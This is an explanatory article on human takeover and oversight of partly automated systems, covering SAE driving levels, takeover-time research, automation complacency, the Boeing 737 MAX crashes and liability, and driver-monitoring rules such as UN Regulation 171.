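# Human intervention in partly automated systems and liability when it fails

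## Levels of automation and who must act at each

A partly automated system does most of a task and leaves the rest to a person, who may have to watch it, approve its actions, take over from it or stop it. Suppose a car is keeping its lane and distance on a motorway, and the person in the driver's seat has nothing to do. Roadworks ahead have shifted the traffic sideways, and the cones contradict the painted lines. The software follows the lines and cannot handle the conflict, so someone or something has to brake or steer within seconds. If that does not happen and the car hits a road worker, the next question is who pays for the injury.

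The party that should have acted is usually the operator or the developer. The operator is the person or organisation that uses or supervises the system while it runs, such as a driver, a hospital or a fleet company. The developer is the company that designs and supplies the system, which for a car is generally the manufacturer. The kind of system in the car determines which of them should have dealt with the cones.

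### The driving levels

The usual way of sorting these systems comes from an engineering society. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of driverless-vehicle companies that the whole industry had adopted them. The document runs to 41 pages, but a short test recovers most of it: who watches the road, and who is the fallback? The fallback is whoever must respond when the system breaks down or reaches its operating limits, meaning the edge of the roads, speeds, weather or tasks for which its developer designed it. (Engineers call these limits the operational design domain.)

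| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives, within operating limits | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives, within operating limits | System | System |
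| 5 | Drives wherever a typically skilled person could | System | System |

The test does not distinguish between Levels 0, 1 and 2, and Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their operating limits. Levels describe individual features rather than whole cars. One vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so the driver's job may change several times in one trip.

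For the roadworks, the most important difference is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the driver supervises throughout. The system cannot recognise some events, so the driver should see the cones and steer without waiting for a prompt. At Level 3 the driver may look away. The system must detect that it is about to exceed its limits, send a takeover request (a signal to resume control) and keep driving for "at least several seconds", according to SAE International. In experiments, people often fail to take over in that time.

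SAE International explains the difference between monitoring and being receptive with a fire alarm, which people can hear without watching it. Similarly, the Level 3 user has no duty to monitor but must be able to notice a request and turn to the road. The user must also react to an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre, even without a request, but is not expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

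At Level 2, the driver is responsible for catching errors the system fails to detect, such as misreading traffic cones. At Level 3, a person reading a book behind the wheel is not responsible for catching the same error if the system sends no request to take over.

At Level 4, the system must be able to carry out its own fallback stop without relying on a person. It might pull onto the shoulder and switch on the hazard lights to reach what standards call a minimal risk condition. The occupant can therefore be asleep. Some Level 3 features can also stop the vehicle themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot do so in every case that requires it.

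The levels describe the role that the design gives the person, whatever the person is actually doing, and do not assign liability. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. SAE International calls the levels "technical rather than legal", so the label does not by itself make the driver liable at Level 2 or the manufacturer liable at Level 3. Some countries have since passed traffic laws that draw similar lines, but what is legally binding there is the statute rather than the SAE level.

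The public also gets unclear information about the levels. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes manufacturers selling hands-off systems as "Level 2+", which suggests something close to Level 3 although the driver must still supervise. SAE International's numbers name categories without ranking them, but nearly everyone reads them as a ranking. The paper's workshop included only seven experts, all based in Europe, so its findings are suggestive at best. Its other evidence is harder to dismiss. Kim and colleagues found that owners' manuals for Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, used brand names instead of stating the level. They also cite a survey, conducted before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

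Such a mistake can leave no one watching the road. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse. A revision of the standard may help. The German standards institute DIN, on its project page *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, dates the start of that work to August 2023, but the 2021 text is still in general use.

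### Approving, interrupting, reviewing

SAE International wrote its levels of automation for road vehicles. Hospitals and software companies also have to decide who must act when a system is partly automated, but for them it is more useful to ask when a person gets involved. The person can approve each action before it happens, monitor the system and interrupt it, or review what it did afterwards.

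Approval is common with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as buying goods or editing files. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation step when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. An agent about to transfer money, for example, would stop and wait for consent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a confirmation step in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes as the reviewer directs.

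Monitoring looks more like Level 2 driving. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models monitoring as a continuous loop of observing, deciding and intervening, and gives the example of a radiologist who notices and overrides a wrong output from a diagnostic system. Review afterwards suits actions that do little damage or that someone can undo. For example, if an agent only browses web pages, a person can check its log later.

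The arrangements differ in practice by what happens when the person does nothing. If the approver does nothing, the payment does not go out, whereas a monitor who does nothing lets the action go ahead. A reviewer arrives after any harm has happened, and can at most reverse it or prevent the next one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) bases its whole classification on this causal difference, treating the approver as a necessary link in the process and the monitor as someone outside it who can correct it. Job titles do not determine the role. A radiologist is an approver if a scan report cannot leave the department without their signature, but a monitor if it goes out unless they object.

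Approval becomes a weaker safeguard with repeated use, although it looks like the safest choice because nothing happens by default. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that people review worse when requests are frequent or hurried, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reserves the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and placed to monitor and intervene, so approving decisions is not enough to qualify. That definition seems too strict, because an approver who reads each request and refuses one in fifty has prevented something. But it is a sound warning about evidence, since a signature on every decision doesn't show that anyone reviewed them.

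The Level 3 driver fits none of these arrangements well, because that person waits for a request to take over rather than approving, watching or auditing manoeuvres. The outcome then depends on how well the developer has designed that request.

### The parts of an intervention protocol

An intervention point is a defined moment or condition at which a person must or may approve, correct, take over or stop the system. Its protocol has eight parts: operating limits, monitoring of the person, a trigger, a warning, a time budget, authority to override, a fallback stop and a record. The roadworks example shows what each part does.

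The operating limits come first because they determine whether the system should be running on a given stretch of road. A Level 3 or 4 feature must enforce its own limits and prevent engagement outside them. At Level 2, the standard leaves the driver to judge whether engagement is appropriate, although a developer may build in a block. Next, the system may monitor the person. In cars, sensors estimate attention from the force on the steering wheel or from a camera pointed at the face. SAE International regards this as useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, since a Level 4 system can stop safely without anyone's help.

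The trigger is the condition that calls for a person to intervene. For the car, it might be a failed radar sensor or lane markings that stay obscured for too long. For an AI agent, it might be unusual behaviour or a mounting bill. The system then warns the person, by sound, light or vibration in a car and by an on-screen message for an agent.

The time budget runs from the first warning to the last moment at which a response can still prevent harm. Say the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the warning sounds 240 metres before the cones. If the only remedy is to stop, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, stopping takes

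$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 75 \text{ metres.}$$

The driver must therefore be braking by the time the car has covered 165 metres, which leaves 5.5 seconds. Bloomfield and colleagues count the time until the crash itself, which gives the driver 8 seconds. Their figure makes the design look better than it is, because braking that starts in the last 2.5 seconds is too late to stop the car before the cones. Each second the software takes to detect a problem also reduces the time the driver has to respond.

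A person's authority to override a system depends on what they can actually change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort human roles by this measure and illustrate them with a route planner. At the low end, the user can only accept or refuse a single route. In the middle, the user chooses from several. At the high end, the program repeatedly prompts the user for input that shapes the plan from the start, and it may even suggest a train. In cars, the user's power to take over varies with the level of automation. A Level 3 system must hand over at once when the user asks, while a Level 4 system may delay, for instance in the middle of a tight bend.

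If nobody responds to the warning, the system makes its fallback stop. Stopping can itself be dangerous, since a stationary car in a live motorway lane is a hazard, so the developer has to weigh it against continuing or trying to reach the shoulder. The choice is simpler for a software agent waiting for approval, which can usually just not act, though a job abandoned halfway may leave files in an inconsistent state. The system also needs to record when it sent the warning, what the warning contained and what the person did, because without that record no one can later tell whether the warning came too late or the driver reacted too slowly.

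Chiodo and colleagues also classify the ways these set-ups fail. They list fatigue, stress and excessive trust in the machine under the human component. They list late notification, too little reaction time and too little power to intervene under process and workflow, which someone other than the person at the controls designed. An investigator who records all of these as "human error" has therefore prejudged who is to blame.

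### The basic liability concepts

Courts decide under civil law who compensates the injured road worker, and under criminal law whether the state punishes anyone. One crash can lead to both a civil and a criminal case, which are separate proceedings with different standards of proof. In common-law countries, a civil claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Insurance can cover damages but can't spare anyone a prison sentence, which is one reason the person in the driver's seat may fear the criminal case more. Many countries can also prosecute companies.

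A person or company is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this harms someone to whom they owed that care. A driver may be negligent in watching a film at Level 2, a fleet company in skipping a sensor repair, and a developer in releasing software after too little testing. Each is judged against what a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position, so a driver's slow reaction should be judged differently after 5.5 seconds of warning than after half a second.

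Product liability concerns the product itself. A design defect is a flaw in the developer's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous in law. Every car of that model has the defect, even if it was built correctly. Lawyers for the injured worker will often try to show that a safer design was available at a tolerable cost, such as one with an earlier takeover request or a camera that detects closed eyes. Failure to warn is a separate claim. It applies when the product might have been acceptable had the developer told users about a danger they could not be expected to know, such as a system that cannot identify the correct path when cones and painted lines conflict. A warning in the manual may defeat this claim but not the design claim, because a warning does not always excuse a hazard that the developer could easily have removed.

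Strict liability means liability without proof of carelessness. In a product case against the developer, the worker would still have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. When the alleged defect is in the design, strict liability differs less from negligence than this definition suggests, because a court deciding whether a design is unreasonably dangerous will often ask much the same questions about risks, costs and alternatives that it would ask about the designer's care.

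More than one of these claims can succeed, and comparative fault divides the damages among the parties by their percentage of the blame. Suppose the worker's losses come to $1 million, and the court puts 50% of the fault on the driver, 40% on the developer and 10% on the worker, who had stepped outside the cones. The worker recovers $900,000, of which the driver owes $500,000 and the developer $400,000. Some US states, however, give nothing to a claimant whose own share is about half or more. In some places the worker may collect the full $900,000 from either defendant, who must then recover the other's share from them, so a developer with 40% of the fault can end up paying the full amount if the driver has no money.

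## How long people need to take over, and why they are often late

The driver approaching the roadworks had 5.5 seconds to start braking. Someone already driving by hand reacts to sudden braking ahead in about one second, but someone reading a magazine while the car drives itself usually needs several seconds, and a few people take far longer. A warning that gives the average driver enough time can therefore come too late for a slower driver, who may then hit the road worker.

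### The time-budget condition

After a warning, a person has to notice it, look up, understand the scene, decide what to do and act. The action must then take effect, because a car does not stop the moment a foot touches the pedal. The steps overlap a little, since hands can move towards the wheel while the eyes are still searching. If each term counts only the time that its step adds, a safe takeover requires

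$$L > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}}$$

Here $L$ is the lead time, from the warning until the car would reach the hazard at its current speed. Many researchers call $L$ the time budget. The roadworks example used a stricter budget, $L - t_{\text{effect}}$, which has to exceed only the first five terms.

At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second. If the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, as before, it needs 93 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.8 seconds without braking.

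| Lead time at 120 km/h | Distance to the hazard | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 67 m | None, the car is already too close to stop |
| 5 s | 167 m | 2.2 s |
| 7 s | 233 m | 4.2 s |
| 10 s | 333 m | 7.2 s |

Swerving can take less room than stopping, provided the next lane is free and the driver knows it.

The condition has to hold for slow responders as well. If a developer wants 99 drivers in 100 to make it, the lead time must exceed the 99th percentile of the total. A lead time equal to the mean total would leave somewhat fewer than half of drivers too late. (It is fewer than half because response times bunch at the fast end and trail off in a long slow tail, which pulls the mean above the median.)

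### What the experiments measured

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the early experiments, and later studies copied many of its design choices. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h, told them the automation was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a tone and a dashboard icon asked the driver to take over. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane, either 5 or 7 seconds ahead. The middle lane was empty. A second, smaller group met the same crash while driving by hand, with no warning sound.

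Drivers given 5 seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Those given 7 seconds took 3.10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.66. Both groups steered later, at 2.27 and 3.65 seconds respectively. Those driving by hand in the 5-second version needed only 1.23 seconds, excluding one who moved before the crash was visible.

Going by the table, the average driver in the 5-second group began to brake less than 0.2 seconds before the last moment at which braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. Anyone slightly slower had to brake harder or swerve. Drivers given two more seconds of warning used about one of them before touching the brake, so they gained only about one second for manoeuvring.

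Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers that were not emergencies. They thought researchers had concentrated on critical events and neglected ordinary handovers, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes the experiment. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph in moderate traffic, once while watching the road and once while reading *National Geographic*. With no obstacle and no deadline, a recorded voice asked them to resume control, which the experimenters had told them to do only when it felt safe.

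People took a median of 4.57 seconds to take over when they had no magazine to read and 6.06 seconds when they had one. Individual times varied widely, from 1.98 to 25.75 seconds without the magazine and from 3.18 to 20.99 seconds with it.

The 25.75 seconds does not show how long some drivers need in an emergency, because nobody in this experiment was about to hit anything. But the set-up also made drivers quicker, because the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. They were practised and expecting the next one, unlike someone who hears the first request after an hour of motorway driving. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier papers, which had allowed a mean lead time of 6.37 seconds and found a mean response time of 2.96 seconds. Most of those papers did not report the range, which is the figure a designer most needs.

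*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest pooling of results, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average take-over times. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

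Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause than comparing different laboratories. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, or 44 metres at 120 km/h. People took over one second faster the second time than the first. They responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual warning, though few studies tested this. Age made no consistent difference. Longer time budgets added 1.35 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people's motivation to respond quickly rather than their ability, because people with time to spare use it to check mirrors or adjust their seat. They therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a design goal.

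In their data, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the differences between drivers. A developer who adds one second for phone use because the mean rises by one second has probably added too little for the slowest drivers.

These averages exclude drivers who never respond, which makes them too low, but they may also be too high in another respect, because only five of the 129 studies used a real car and people may hurry less when the crash is simulated. Some figures from real roads are faster, such as the 0.84 seconds that Google reported in 2015, but those came from professional test drivers whose job was to watch. Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time budget from their data because, they argue, accidents come from extreme cases such as a driver who is asleep.

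After reviewing 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) suggest in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the car should predict how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation, then add a buffer. Across the ten experiments they could use, the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, for a total lead time of nearly 9 seconds. The mean buffer partly depends on which time budgets researchers happened to test. Liang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget recommended in each experiment, and in eight of the ten, that was the longest budget tested or a longer one.

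Liang and colleagues conclude that extra warning time improves results only up to a point. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, found no universally accepted threshold for warning time. Earlier studies pointed to about 7 seconds, and the UN regulation for Level 3 lane keeping requires at least 10. Hua and colleagues consider 10 seconds often enough for a driver doing something undemanding, but possibly too little for one who is deeply absorbed or faces a sudden obstacle.

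### Reacting quickly and driving well

All these times end at the driver's first deliberate input, so they reveal little about whether that input was any good. Gold and colleagues measured the car's peak acceleration after the request to see how violently people braked or steered. It averaged 6.81 m/s² in the 5-second group, compared with 2.89 m/s² for people driving by hand. In the 7-second group, it averaged 5.67 m/s², compared with 1.78 m/s². The two extra seconds did not bring the distracted drivers close to normal driving, and the difference between the 5- and 7-second groups was not statistically significant.

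Most of the drivers who changed lane did so without looking over their shoulder, so they didn't know the lane was empty. Three people in the 5-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder with an open lane beside them. Some of these responses would have counted as successes in a study that measured only takeover time.

People given very short warnings usually fail at the manoeuvre itself. iMotions, a research-software company, describes an experiment in which people were watching a video when the automation handed back control. Few of those given 2 seconds' warning got past the hazard safely, while most of those given 5 or 8 seconds did.

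The fast and slow parts of a driver's response also depend on different factors. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner. Awareness did little to help predict when they made their first conscious input, which depended more on their spare mental capacity. A hand on the wheel after one second is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready to steer.

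A warning designed for emergencies can create danger in an ordinary handover. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson says that giving drivers, for example, seven seconds' warning could make them swerve or brake harshly. That is acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but otherwise it endangers the cars behind.

The best recent evidence about what happens after the first input comes from real roads. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They excluded turns, planned lane changes and stops at lights, leaving 6,206 events. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged.

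The main measure was time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the closing cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. These times measure $t_{\text{effect}}$, the last term of the condition, in traffic.

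A falling time to collision does not prove that the driver is failing. With gap $s$, closing speed $c$ and braking $b$ relative to the car ahead, Wang and Zhou show that

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

so the figure starts to rise only once $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$. Take a gap of 40 metres closing at 10 metres per second. Time to collision is 4 seconds, and it begins to improve when relative braking passes 2.5 m/s². Yet steady braking of just over half that, 1.25 m/s², would avoid the crash. A driver can be doing enough while the number is still getting worse. The practical difficulty is that a car which judges the takeover complete at disengagement has stopped assessing it at about the time when the margin is thinnest.

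The sample includes only takeovers that happened, so it leaves out cases where drivers should have intervened and did not. The people who recorded the takeovers had fitted their cars with openpilot, an open-source driving system, and are probably keener on the technology than most.

### Why people stop watching

At Level 2 the driver often has to notice a problem without any warning. Eriksson's thesis cites earlier experiments in which a car ahead braked suddenly just as the automation failed. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, took 2.13 seconds to brake, and those who also had assisted steering took 2.48 seconds. That is more than a second slower than in manual driving, which adds around 40 metres of travel at 120 km/h.

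*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is hard to prevent through design. Designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people to do whatever they could not automate, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But people monitor badly, and taking over needs skills that fade without practice. The better the automation, the less practice operators get and the more unusual the situations in which they have to act. In a 1997 simulator experiment, also cited in Eriksson's thesis, more than a third of drivers failed to regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed.

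Vigilance decline was the first of these effects to be measured. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people stare for two hours at a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. He reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Because the drop came early, shorter shifts only partly solve the problem.

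Automation complacency is a separate problem, in which people check automation less after seeing it work well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and had to step in if it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant, and about 82% when it had varied. People whose only job was to watch the gauges did well in both conditions, which suggests that complacency depends mostly on how busy people divide their attention.

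The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency", arguing that checking a reliable machine less often may be rational and that an operator who checks it at a sensible rate will still miss some failures. This seems right, and it matters for blame because a driver who has covered 10,000 kilometres without a fault has learned from experience that looking away for three seconds is safe, even though the law treats it as a bad decision.

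Automation bias goes further, because the person relies on the machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a similar monitoring task, some with an automated aid that announced events and some without. Both groups could see accurate gauges. On events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges.

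Even diligent, careful people experience these effects, so telling operators to pay attention is a poor remedy, and carmakers have turned to driver monitoring instead. Attentive operators can also respond too late. The best-documented case of people failing to take over as expected involved trained professionals with their hands on the controls.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people: Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

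MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Lion Air jet that sensor, a recently fitted replacement, read about 21 degrees too high. Once the crew retracted the flaps, the false reading triggered MCAS even though the aircraft was climbing normally.

Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with a thumb switch on the control column and trim the nose back up. But if the sensor still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

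A pair of cutout switches would have ended the cycle by disconnecting the stabiliser motor. In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to hold the aircraft level, trim against the movement and, if it persisted, use those switches from memory. Boeing allowed about four seconds for this response, in line with US certification guidance. The four seconds are commonly broken down as one to recognise the problem and three to react. The stabiliser travels 1.1 degrees in that time, less than half of a full command. Boeing rated the failure "major", two grades below "catastrophic", on the basis of these assumptions, and that rating helped justify using a single sensor.

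Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second figure. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic. A delay that long would have allowed the first command to finish.

The US National Transportation Safety Board identified a further flaw in September 2019. In its simulator tests, Boeing had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the test pilots faced one problem without the others that the airline crews had to handle at the same time. Around take-off, the false sensor reading set off the crews' stick shaker, which loudly vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Lion Air's pilots also had warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, each with its own checklist.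 The alert that would have pointed to the sensor worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Lion Air's manuals did not describe MCAS, and the stabiliser stopped whenever the pilot trimmed, so the fault did not look much like the continuous runaway that crews had trained for.

These pilots noticed the problem at once and acted repeatedly, but they took too long to understand it. The previous evening, another Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and used the cutout switches, but only after several nose-down movements and with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The procedure could work, but hardly in four seconds. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They appear from the recorded data to have restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose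 down again.

Others shared the fault with Boeing. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. These criticisms are fair, but a safety assessment has to allow for crews who make such mistakes when many alarms go off at once.

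Boeing paid most of the money. In January 2021 it settled a federal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States for $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty. The charge concerned what two of its technical pilots had told regulators about MCAS, not the four-second assumption. Prosecutors tried one of the two, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. That September Boeing paid another $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle civil charges that they had misled investors.

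The criminal case against Boeing resumed in 2024, when the Justice Department decided that the company had broken the terms of the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. A new agreement in May 2025 added $444.5 million for the families and let the company avoid a trial, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. Relatives of the dead appealed the dismissal.

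In the civil suits over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. Most families then settled. The first jury to reach a verdict, in Chicago in November 2025, awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg. Because Boeing had conceded liability, the jury had to decide only the amount, not whether the four-second assumption made the design defective or how much of the fault was the pilots'.

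## Keeping the driver attentive in partly automated cars

The 737 MAX crews knew at once that something was wrong, but the driver of a Level 2 car may not. The driver may be reading a message when the software makes a mistake, and the car may give no warning.

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that the car has to manage drivers' attention because they grow complacent as the automation proves reliable. Developers can design the car to block the automation outside its operating limits, check whether the driver is attentive, warn a driver who isn't, slow down if the warnings fail, and lock the driver out of the automation after repeated lapses.

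### Refusing to run in the wrong place

A car can use its map and satellite position to determine whether it is on a motorway or a street with junctions, and its cameras to check whether the lane markings are legible. General Motors' Super Cruise works only on roads that the company has mapped. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering feature was for motorways without cross traffic, but let drivers use it elsewhere. They could use it on the Florida road where, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, a Model S ran a stop sign in 2019 and killed Naibel Benavides Leon.

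Blocking the feature on unsuitable roads fails when the car cannot measure the limit. Road markings fade gradually and haze thickens into fog, so there is no obvious moment when the road becomes unsuitable. Koopman argues that the software should enforce these limits, since a driver cannot know how much paint the camera needs. Drivers rarely need a trick to get round this safeguard. If the developer has left the decision to them, they just switch the feature on, often because it worked recently on a similar road.

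### Watching the hands and the eyes

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, distinguishes between indirect and direct driver monitoring. Indirect monitoring infers the driver's state from signals such as steering input, while direct monitoring uses a sensor to observe the driver.

The usual indirect method measures torque, the small twisting force that a hand puts on the wheel. It cannot detect where the driver is looking, so someone can steer with one hand and type with the other undetected. It also misses hands that rest on the wheel without turning it, so it warns some drivers who are doing what the manual asks. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, written for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, Mütze (2024) points out that drivers of some cars can defeat the system by hanging a weight on the wheel. Koopman adds that some drivers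 have used purpose-made devices.

A camera pointed at the face can detect a driver who is looking at their lap or a touchscreen. If something hides the eyes, the software can estimate gaze from the position of the head, but the European Commission warns that this estimate is rough and sometimes wrong. Drivers have worn sunglasses to block the tracking, or held a phone above the steering wheel to seem to be watching the road. A driver who reads a long message in eight quick looks may also never trigger a timer set for one long look, which is why Euro NCAP treats repeated short glances as a separate kind of distraction.

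Neither sensor can tell whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

### Warning, slowing down and locking out

Warnings depend on what the sensor detects. They usually start with a light or message, add sound or vibration, and end with an instruction to take over. They show whether the driver responds, but the driver can often silence them by nudging the wheel or looking up briefly.

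If the driver kept their hands off the wheel, the older European rules in UN Regulation 79 required the system to show a warning after 15 seconds, add a sound after 30 and switch itself off after another 30, leaving an inattentive driver in a car that had stopped steering. Mütze calculates that a car at 120 km/h could travel two kilometres in that minute. Koopman recommends that the car drive more cautiously until the driver is attentive again, and stop in a suitable place if that doesn't happen. This protects a driver who has fainted or fallen asleep, but has no effect on one who answers every warning and then goes back to the phone.

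A lockout is meant for drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention. The car counts the lapses its sensors detect and, after too many, disables the feature for the rest of the trip or for several days. If the count resets when the car restarts, the driver can clear it by pulling over and switching the car off. Short lockouts may also do little to change drivers' behavior. The driver in the Benavides crash had 23 of them on record.

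### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes most of these safeguards a condition for approving new Level 2 systems. UNECE vehicle rules apply in the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States or Canada. The regulation took effect in September 2024 and requires a car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. It also sets a deadline for each successive step when the car is moving faster than 10 km/h.

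| Lapse | First warning | Stronger warning | Order to take over | Car begins to stop itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | 13 s | 18 s |
| Hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | Not specified | 25 s |
| Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road | 10 s | 20 s | Not specified | 30 s |

The times run from the start of the lapse. At 120 km/h, a car travels 600 metres in 18 seconds and 833 metres in 25 seconds, so the regulation is much stricter than its predecessor. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away, which matters because the dashboard holds the touchscreen and, in many cars, the driver's phone.

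The other requirements are looser. The system must "aim to" detect its operating limits, and a manufacturer may leave some undetected if it satisfies the approval authority that this is safe. A driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for only 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer must have a strategy for handling repeated short glances. UNECE also concedes that the monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road.

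The lockout requirement is weaker still. Manufacturers have to disable the system for the rest of the trip only if the car has had to start stopping itself more than once, which means the driver has ignored the entire warning sequence twice. Someone who looks away for seven seconds at a time and always looks up before the stronger warning could do this throughout a long trip without triggering a mandatory lockout. Manufacturers may set stricter conditions.

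Mütze argued before the vote that five seconds was too long to let drivers look away. He cited a study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's distraction rule for ordinary cars normally requires a warning after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. He wanted the same limit for partly automated cars, or preferably two seconds, but the countries kept five.

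The two-second figure may overstate the risk while the car is holding its lane, because it predates these systems and includes drifting that the software would prevent. It is more relevant to hazards that the software misses. If the driver looks down just as a stationary queue comes into view five seconds ahead, and the software misses it, a reminder triggered after five seconds arrives at about the moment of impact. A five-second limit can discourage long glances, but it cannot prevent a crash in this situation.

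### Taking the hands off the wheel

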